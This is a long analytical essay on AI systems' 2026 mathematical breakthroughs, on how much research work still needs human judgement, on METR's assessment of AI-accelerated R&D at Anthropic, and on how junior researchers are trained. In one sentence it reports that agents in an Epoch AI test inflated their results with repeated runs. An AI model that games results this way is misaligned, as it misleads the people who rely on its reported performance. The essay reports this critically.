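Another of the October results involved choosing a new approach when the usual one had stalled. The problem asks how many colours it takes to paint a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with a network of 1,581 points. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch says in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that he assumed OpenAI's model had ruled out five by finding a larger network.

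The model first proved that if five colours are enough, they are enough for a colouring whose regions are well behaved in a weak technical sense. It then proved that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new. Choosing this approach took a little research taste, and the model did better here than tests in which models choose between proposals would suggest.

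### An algorithm from a public model

OpenAI's internal models are hard for outsiders to examine, but the next case involved a released product. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns joined by cable. The best earlier method that made no random choices took time proportional to $n\,\alpha(n)$, where $n$ is the size of the network and $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network anyone could build. Theorists had tried for decades to remove that factor, although removing it makes little practical difference. Moshkovitz spent roughly two years on the problem.

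On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

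People had chosen this problem long before, and the model supplied the ideas. The three researchers did much of the work that people usually expect to leave to a machine, such as checking and tidying up. They would have used the same model weights as any other customer, so anything carried over between sessions must have been text. This is strong evidence that original work does not require continual learning, at least for solving a stated problem.

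The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of another conjecture from the 1970s, that no short formula-like computation can produce a quantity called the permanent. Aaronson says the two proofs appear to use similar techniques, and that neither uses the elaborate research programme mathematicians had built to attack the conjecture. The similarity may mean the argument is a natural one. It also fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies tend to have the same ideas.

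### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If each number were prime with that probability, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the error in this estimate for primes up to $n$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million.

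On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Alpöge did much more than write a prompt. According to him, he had planned as a student to take on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He was combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him.

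One of Claude's contributions concerned an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method counts points by building a function that has a repeated zero at each of them. The function can have only so many zeros in total, which limits the number of points. Mathematicians normally use derivatives to define repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude were looking at chains of operations called theta lifts, where each lift could imitate one repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments.

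Alpöge's published timeline starts on 6 October, so the project ran for about six weeks, and a person who learned continually was involved throughout. This makes the project weaker evidence that research can do without such a person than the spanning tree algorithm is. But Alpöge writes that he has little mastery of the mathematics in the later steps, so although his long preparation helped to choose the approach, it could not have supplied the ideas that finished the proof.

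He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed his checks, including a check by a separately written program. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

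Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. AI may help them do this. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with help from three companies' AI tools, though thirteen of the statements it relied on were left unproved. A comment on Aaronson's post points to an announcement that Alessandro Masullo may have proved the result months earlier, in a small fraction of the pages.

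### Shared findings and borrowed methods

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents also proved a similar result, without an outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already proved the Euler result with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first.

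Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The pair had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force in their version wasn't smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, considers them the heroes of the story.

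In this case the system clearly kept what it learned. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, and agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. OpenAI's staff used software to share useful insights from each group with the others. They also gave the agents the finished Euler proof and switched them to a further-trained version of the model once it was available. Their proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. So an agent could build on the work of thousands of others without changing its own weights, while the new weights came from the developer's general training. Staff made the largest judgement of taste when, after seeing the Euler result, they decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem and moved agents to it.

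People directed even more of the search for record elliptic curves. An elliptic curve comes from an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2x + 1$, and a simple rule combines two solutions in fractions to make another. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate essentially all the rest. In 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. In September, Bischoff reported in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the record in days, after mathematicians had searched for years.

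Elkies had regained the record by 17 October, as Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that day. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists the 32 independent solutions. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered the race under a headline about AI's current limits. The searches show how much a model can speed up a good method, but a person had found the method 20 years earlier.

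Between May and November, AI went from disproving one conjecture in geometry to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Much of that improvement came from newer models, and none of it required a released model to learn from experience on the job. For this kind of work, developers have been able to make up for the lack of continual learning by training the next version.

### Problems that AI did not choose

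In every case so far, people had decided that the problem was important, usually decades before a model was given it. The philosopher Toby Ord based an argument on this point in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* in August 2026, before the results on Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and Riemann. He describes mathematical work as a ladder with proof in the middle. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and most symbolic manipulation over the past 40 years. Proof is next, but asking the right questions and opening new fields are higher up. He argues that until AI can do both, there will be some deep work that only people can do.

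To show why questions matter, Ord first counts the possible lines of text. Eighty characters drawn from 50 symbols can form about $10^{136}$ lines, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones are too numerous to examine. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem by going through statements in order. Being good at judging which questions matter would not help either, because there are too many to judge one by one, yet mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the good ones.

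He also measures how much of a discovery is already in its question. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, the corresponding yes-or-no question contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one. This is correct as a measure of information but a poor guide to effort, since mathematicians have spent 167 years on the last bit of the Riemann hypothesis.

The counting argument has a weakness, because possible proofs multiply just as fast as possible questions, and models have learned to find good proofs even though they can't search through all of them. Ord makes a better point about training. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof, but they have no comparable reward for a good question and no good test of the ability to ask one. He says there is little evidence either way, and that AI may well learn to ask good questions soon.

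Ord values new fields of mathematics most, such as probability theory and the geometry of four or more dimensions, because they let people ask questions that nobody could express before. He observes that someone could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet those ideas took another two thousand years to appear. This complicates the claim that original concepts come from long experience, because generations of mathematicians learned continually throughout their careers and still missed ideas that needed very little background.

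In his November reply, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that progress has favoured work such as finding counterexamples over building theories. But he restates Ord's point as a remarkable fact about AI, that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel and Ord agree about what AI has done but differ over what to emphasise. Patel's point undermines the idea that solving a famous problem requires the ability to choose one, but Ord's still holds for choosing problems and founding fields, where these results prove little because the systems were hardly ever asked to try.

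Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) mentions some exceptions, programs that formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. Ord doubts that such conjectures are any good. On 7 December, Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory and said the key had been to find "the right definition". This is a stronger challenge to Ord, because finding the right definition sounds much more like founding a field than answering a question.

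However, he had not published the definition, the proofs or the Lean files. In *The Singularity*, Woit (2026) writes that if AI agents found a definition that the leading mathematicians in the area could not, this would be "a new era". In a comment on the post, the mathematician Yiannis Sakellaridis speculates that the definition extends work by Peter Scholze and others. He thinks that if most of the results follow from that, AI is still far from doing research autonomously.

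In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains about people who dismiss each new AI achievement as unimpressive and promise to reconsider after the next. His complaint mostly doesn't apply to Ord's argument, because Ord said in advance what would count. But nobody can quickly tell whether a question was important or a field was worth founding.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expects people and machines to divide the work differently from how Khanna, Putterman and Song did. In June he described a future of "big mathematics" (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison 2026), in which large collaborations would break problems into pieces, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. Moshkovitz also imagines people with vision using AI to check and carry out their ideas. People may still choose directions this way, but the spanning tree paper shows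 that they can't assume they will do the creative part of solving a problem. Ord thinks mathematicians would feel demoted if they only explained AI's proofs, and would prefer them to move up to setting the subject's direction.

### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematical results can be checked reliably and with little effort. Aaronson noted on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean proof, whereas several without one had failed. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

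Good checking makes it worthwhile to try again and again. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

A proof checker will pick out the roughly three correct answers from 300 plausible arguments. Without it, the user has no easy way to tell which ones work. A failed proof attempt also uses only computing time, so a company can abandon it without losing materials or harming anyone.

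Because models can make repeated attempts, published successes also don't show how often they fail. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the company's August results as a selection. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying the company had tried other major problems without success. With its October release, OpenAI did publish statistics on how many problems it had attempted. A low success rate would not weaken the counterexamples, since one is enough, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on AI for a particular problem.

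Mathematicians also write down most of what a newcomer needs. The number theory behind the unit distance result was in books and papers, so the model could learn it during training. Mathematicians even write down good questions, thousands of them from Erdős alone.

### Other kinds of research

Fixed weights do not by themselves prevent a model from producing a new and valuable idea, and this should hold outside mathematics too. It is much less certain that models can find such ideas reliably where checking is slow or the relevant knowledge has not been written down.

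Patel thinks the lesson applies even better to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and care about many conjectures mainly because trying to settle them may produce a theory. AI companies mostly want more efficient training or more capable models, and are content with methods that work without a theory. Many advances in AI also came from persistently combining existing ideas, which current models do well. Patel's argument is plausible, but an experiment in AI research costs far more than checking a proof, and chance can make a bad method look good. In Epoch AI's test, agents had a score to aim at but still failed to match a recent human invention, and they inflated their results with repeated runs.

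In a morning, a model could suggest 300 reasons why a biology laboratory's resistant bacteria grow slowly. If each takes two weeks to test and the laboratory can run ten tests at once, testing them all will take more than a year. A negative result might mean only that a reagent had gone bad. The laboratory therefore needs a person or system that can judge in advance which ten explanations to test first. Much of the knowledge that would help is specific to the laboratory and has not been written down. Some sciences are closer to mathematics because they have accurate simulators or large existing data sets, and AI will probably make discoveries in them sooner.

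Much of history's vast written record sits in archives that nobody has scanned. A program can check whether a letter exists and whether a quotation matches it, but not whether the letter explains why a government fell, which historians may disagree about for generations. More attempts could make the results worse, because a model that writes 300 explanations and keeps the most persuasive may keep one that is wrong. Choosing the question is also a larger part of the work than in most of the mathematical cases, because historians have no agreed list of famous problems with yes-or-no answers.

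A designer can produce drafts almost as easily as a mathematician's AI agent can attempt proofs, but the people who will use the result have to judge them. A company can test two versions of a web page on thousands of visitors in a day, but nobody can find out that quickly whether people will still like a building in 30 years. An architect sees only a few of her own buildings grow that old.

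## How much research work still needs people

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and 20 of them go on judgement that only a person can supply, such as choosing an approach and deciding which results to believe. If AI makes the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28. The person still does the same 20 hours of work, but it now makes up 71% of the project's time instead of 20%.

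If a fraction $h$ of the work stays human and AI speeds up the rest by a factor $s$, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

With $h = 0.2$ and $s = 10$, that comes to about 3.6. Raising $s$ to 100 gives only 4.8, and no value of $s$ gives more than 5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share.

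AI can also help with the human step without taking it over. Helping the person reach her judgements in half the time would save 10 hours, more than if the last 8 hours became instantaneous.

Each project still needs a person, but research as a whole may need far fewer people. A researcher who used to do all 100 hours of work on one project can now supply the judgement for five projects in that time. Four in five researchers will then have no work if the number of projects stays the same, but all of them will keep working if cheaper research leads funders to pay for five times as many projects. Even those who are still needed may not be well paid. A skill that the rest of the work depends on can be well paid while few people have it, but if the four displaced researchers can judge as well as the fifth, they will compete for her job.

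Real research is harder to divide than this example. The biologist may notice a bad plate because she has handled the other plates all week. If an agent handles them instead, she might need more than 20 hours to judge the results, or might judge them less well.

### The cost of an agent that forgets

An agent without lasting memory adds to the human part of the work, because someone has to explain the job again each time. Suppose an expert gives it 200 tasks and spends 30 minutes on every briefing. That takes 100 hours of her time. If the briefing falls to 5 minutes after the first ten tasks, the total is

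$$10 \times 30 + 190 \times 5 = 1{,}250 \text{ minutes} \approx 21 \text{ hours}.$$

She saves 79 hours, or about two working weeks. A good file of notes would save as much without any change to the agent's weights, provided she can put what the agent needs into words. A more capable model might also need less briefing from the start.

Forgetting also affects which tasks are worth handing over, because the agent needs jobs explained again. A researcher might spend five minutes explaining a job she could do herself in twenty, but not half an hour. An agent that forgets can therefore be very useful for a three-week analysis but useless for the small jobs that fill much of a laboratory's day. Patel had a similar experience with his transcripts.

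Briefings also lower the limit on how much an agent can speed up the whole project. If the 100-hour project needs 20 half-hour briefings, it takes 38 hours instead of 28, and even an infinitely fast agent could make it only 3.3 times faster.

### What economists assume people will keep

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Most products require many steps, and a step that nobody can speed up holds back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones uses the example of software, which makes up about 2% of American output. Even if AI produced unlimited software for free, output would rise by only about 2%. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer when $h$ is 0.98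 and $s$ is infinite.

Jones assumes that the steps are poor substitutes for one another and that AI takes them over gradually, so people still do some of them at any given time. He doesn't assume that any particular step will always need people. Those who do the remaining steps may earn well in the meantime, because spending shifts towards whatever is still slow and expensive.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb look more directly at original work in *Genius on Demand* (2025). In their model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, while a few geniuses create new knowledge, which gets harder the further it is from what people already know. When AI can also create new knowledge, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may eventually displace routine workers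 altogether.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that people have an advantage in the most original work, so their paper can't count as evidence that this work will stay human. Even if they are right, many research jobs could be at risk, since few scientists spend most of their time on the questions furthest from existing knowledge.

Pascual Restrepo assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. Research might therefore still employ many people even though it no longer needed them. Wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. If $5 of computing could replace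 an hour of a researcher's work, she could not earn much more than $5 for that hour, however valuable her discoveries. Labour's share of total income would fall towards zero.

These economists reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Records from organisations that already use AI heavily are a better guide to that, although the most detailed ones come from companies that sell AI.

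### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most complete outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

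The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that not everyone on the team agreed.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

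METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more.

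Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In October 2026, AI was mostly making Anthropic's researchers faster and had not replaced them in the work that matters most to the company.

But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that the need for human judgement will soon slow progress, at least in AI research. Readers can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

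Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. The public has to take many of METR's conclusions on trust, though none of this suggests that they are wrong.

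### What a doubling implies about researchers

Researchers' own work may have sped up much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on its training compute and the quality of its training methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, the methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

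Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. Suppose the two matter equally, so that

$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

If $C$ follows its old path, $L$ must be four to nine times as large for the rate to be two to three times as high. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the speed-up in researchers' work may now be about tenfold.

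If AI made research ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law the steps it could not speed up must have taken less than a tenth of researchers' time to begin with. The 20 hours in the opening example would make a tenfold speed-up impossible. Setting the direction may take little of the time in AI research. AI may also make judgement faster, because a researcher who can test an idea in an afternoon doesn't have to spend a week deciding whether to test it.

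The tenfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on METR's estimate of a doubling and on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which concerns an earlier model, considers even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported about a twelvefold speed-up, but this came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

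Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do. As an illustration of this kind of model, if coding counts for a third of research output, eight times the code gives twice the output ($8^{1/3} = 2$). Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

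Asking staff how much faster they work with AI is easy but unreliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

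### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or did more in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

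Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks sampled from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted the tasks into categories, then had Claude study how people and AI carried them out. A separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

So Anthropic's Claude graded its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The tasks also came from written records, which is a subtler one. If a researcher looks at a chart, decides an idea won't work and moves on, she may leave no record for Claude to count, so the method is likely to miss some of the tacit judgement in dispute. The scale may also explain part of the sharp rise since February, because a modest improvement can move many tasks across the same threshold at once.

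OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends all day on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that finds something.

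OpenAI also uses the word "researcher" broadly, to mean everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had grown too.

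Both companies have reasons to publish high numbers. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures on code were unaudited and appeared days after it had filed to go public. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has a direct financial interest in promoting the coding agent whose use it measures. But they don't always choose the most impressive figure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the central estimate in its private report was just below a twofold speedup. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

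CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends also tracking how researchers divide their time. Tracking this would be a good test of the opening calculation, which implies that researchers should spend a growing share of their day on judgement.

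### Decisions that people kept

According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text its agents produce. That fraction may understate the agents' role in planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while carrying out the project may take a hundred thousand lines of code.

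People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The strongest models METR has tested can complete much longer tasks half the time, but those tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, whereas a researcher may change her mind halfway through about what she wants.

Anthropic likewise says that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach has reached a dead end. In one project, its agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the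 result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested smaller decisions, using 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

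This suggests that models' everyday research taste is improving without learning on the job, since the later model differed only in having better training. It doesn't show that models choose better than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A judge from the same family of models might also favour Claude's way of working. With 129 cases, chance alone could move either figure by eight or nine points.

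Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even if its models lack good research taste. It says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and that most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true of AI research, but it is less convincing for a field where a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month and has to choose them well.

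The records show who made each decision, but not whether AI could have made it. A company may leave a decision to people because AI would make it badly, or because it wants a person to be accountable for the outcome. Even an AI with excellent judgement might not be allowed to decide whether to release its successor.

### Laboratories and creative firms

Laboratory science has produced no comparable set of records. OpenAI describes scientists using agents for the narrower task of writing and maintaining scientific software. Small academic teams with little engineering experience wrote much of that software to accompany a single paper, so it tends to be slow and fragile. Agents make it easier to fix and let scientists attempt projects that would otherwise have required too much programming. This removes one bottleneck in fields that depend on computing, but it is little evidence of whether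 people or agents come up with the ideas.

Waiting and physical work may limit how fast a biology project can go. Suppose a study takes 100 days, with 30 spent waiting for cultures to grow, 20 on handling them, 20 on judgement, and 30 on analysis and writing. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, the study takes 73 days, about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI also made all the judgements instantly, the study would take 53 days, 50 of them for growing and handling the cultures. The laboratory would still employ someone to do the handling because the AI could not do physical work, so that job would not be evidence that AI could not do original work.

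Advertising agencies, design studios and publishers don't release this kind of data either. The nearest evidence covers people's use of Claude more generally. Anthropic found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted what it wrote. Many of these people probably had a clear idea of what they wanted, so handing over the direction would have defeated the purpose. It would be more useful to know how many hours of a paid commission a creative firm spent drafting, choosing between drafts and talking to the client, before and after it adopted AI. If a designer's client has to look at every draft, producing drafts ten times faster might even lengthen the job by giving the client more to review.

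### Where new experts would come from

The argument that research needs human intuition assumes that people will keep acquiring it. They usually do so through junior work, much of which AI can now do. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model apprenticeship as an exchange in which novices, who can't afford to buy training, do routine work for an expert in return for it.

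Suppose a laboratory pays a junior researcher $40,000 a year, and senior staff spend $10,000 worth of their time teaching her. If her routine work is worth $50,000, the laboratory breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hiring her costs the laboratory $45,000 a year more than using AI. It might still hire her if it expected to benefit once she was an expert, but by then she could have left for another employer.

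AI can also strengthen the exchange by making experts much more productive. Becoming an expert is then worth more, so novices may accept lower pay or a longer apprenticeship. In Garicano and Rayo's model, training survives if AI does more to raise the value of expertise than to replace novices' work, and otherwise collapses. Training in academic science has some extra protection because public grants pay for many doctoral students partly to train them.

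Enrique Ide argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) that automating entry-level tasks raises output at once, but the next generation learns less from working alongside experts. He estimates that this could lower long-term growth in the United States by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. Over 30 years, the higher figure would leave the economy about 10% smaller than it would otherwise be. AI assistants that give novices access to expert knowledge could offset part of the loss, but they could also make it worse by giving people less reason to learn through practice.

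Users of the support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied worked faster even when it broke down, an encouraging sign that people can learn while using AI. But those users were still handling the customers themselves, and junior researchers who only approve an agent's work may learn less.

AI already seems to be replacing some of the contact through which colleagues teach one another. OpenAI reports falling attendance at the sessions where its teams helped researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, the employee said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". The people who built TEA lasers in the 1970s learned about transformers and banister rail through similar contact.

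The 2026 studies of young workers differ on how far AI has reduced entry-level jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

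A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy.

All three studies could be right about their own countries, and they measured different things. A firm that keeps its experienced staff but hires fewer graduates can reduce opportunities to learn while its headcount hardly changes. But a gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI doesn't prove that AI caused it, because the jobs differ in other ways too. The studies also cover young workers in general, and trainee scientists are a small and unusual part of that group.

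Even a sharp fall in training would take years to affect the supply of experienced researchers. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 might lead her own projects in the mid-2030s. Until then, research can rely on people who trained before AI took over the junior work. If AI has acquired good research taste by then, the shortage will matter mainly because fewer people will be able to check its work. If it hasn't, the people who did get the training will be necessary and probably well paid, but there may be too few of them to make full use of AI.

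## Forecasts and surveys of how long people will be needed

A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 has to guess what research will look like in the mid-2030s. The claim that original work will need people "for some years" would reassure her if it meant fifteen years, but not if it meant two. Patel has given dates for his own version of the claim since June 2025, and his reasons for changing them are relevant to how long poor learning can hold AI back.

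### How Patel's dates moved

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. As a test, he proposed that after six months of work, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to existing models, but he thought seven years might be enough because GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop after 2030, since companies could not keep increasing training compute more than fourfold a year.

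In a comment below the essay, someone who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* put even odds on the same kind of learning by the end of 2028. They expected AI to take over software work first and AI research soon afterwards. Research would then speed up so much that an invention otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive within the year.

In December 2025 Patel called that route "super implausible". He didn't see how automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people had sought for most of a century. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that still included 2032.

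In his eight predictions of August 2026, also from the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described what continual learning would change but gave no date for its arrival. He expected AI systems to become more varied, because each would learn from different work. He also expected that a firm that changed its AI supplier would lose something like an employee with months of experience and have to train a replacement from scratch.

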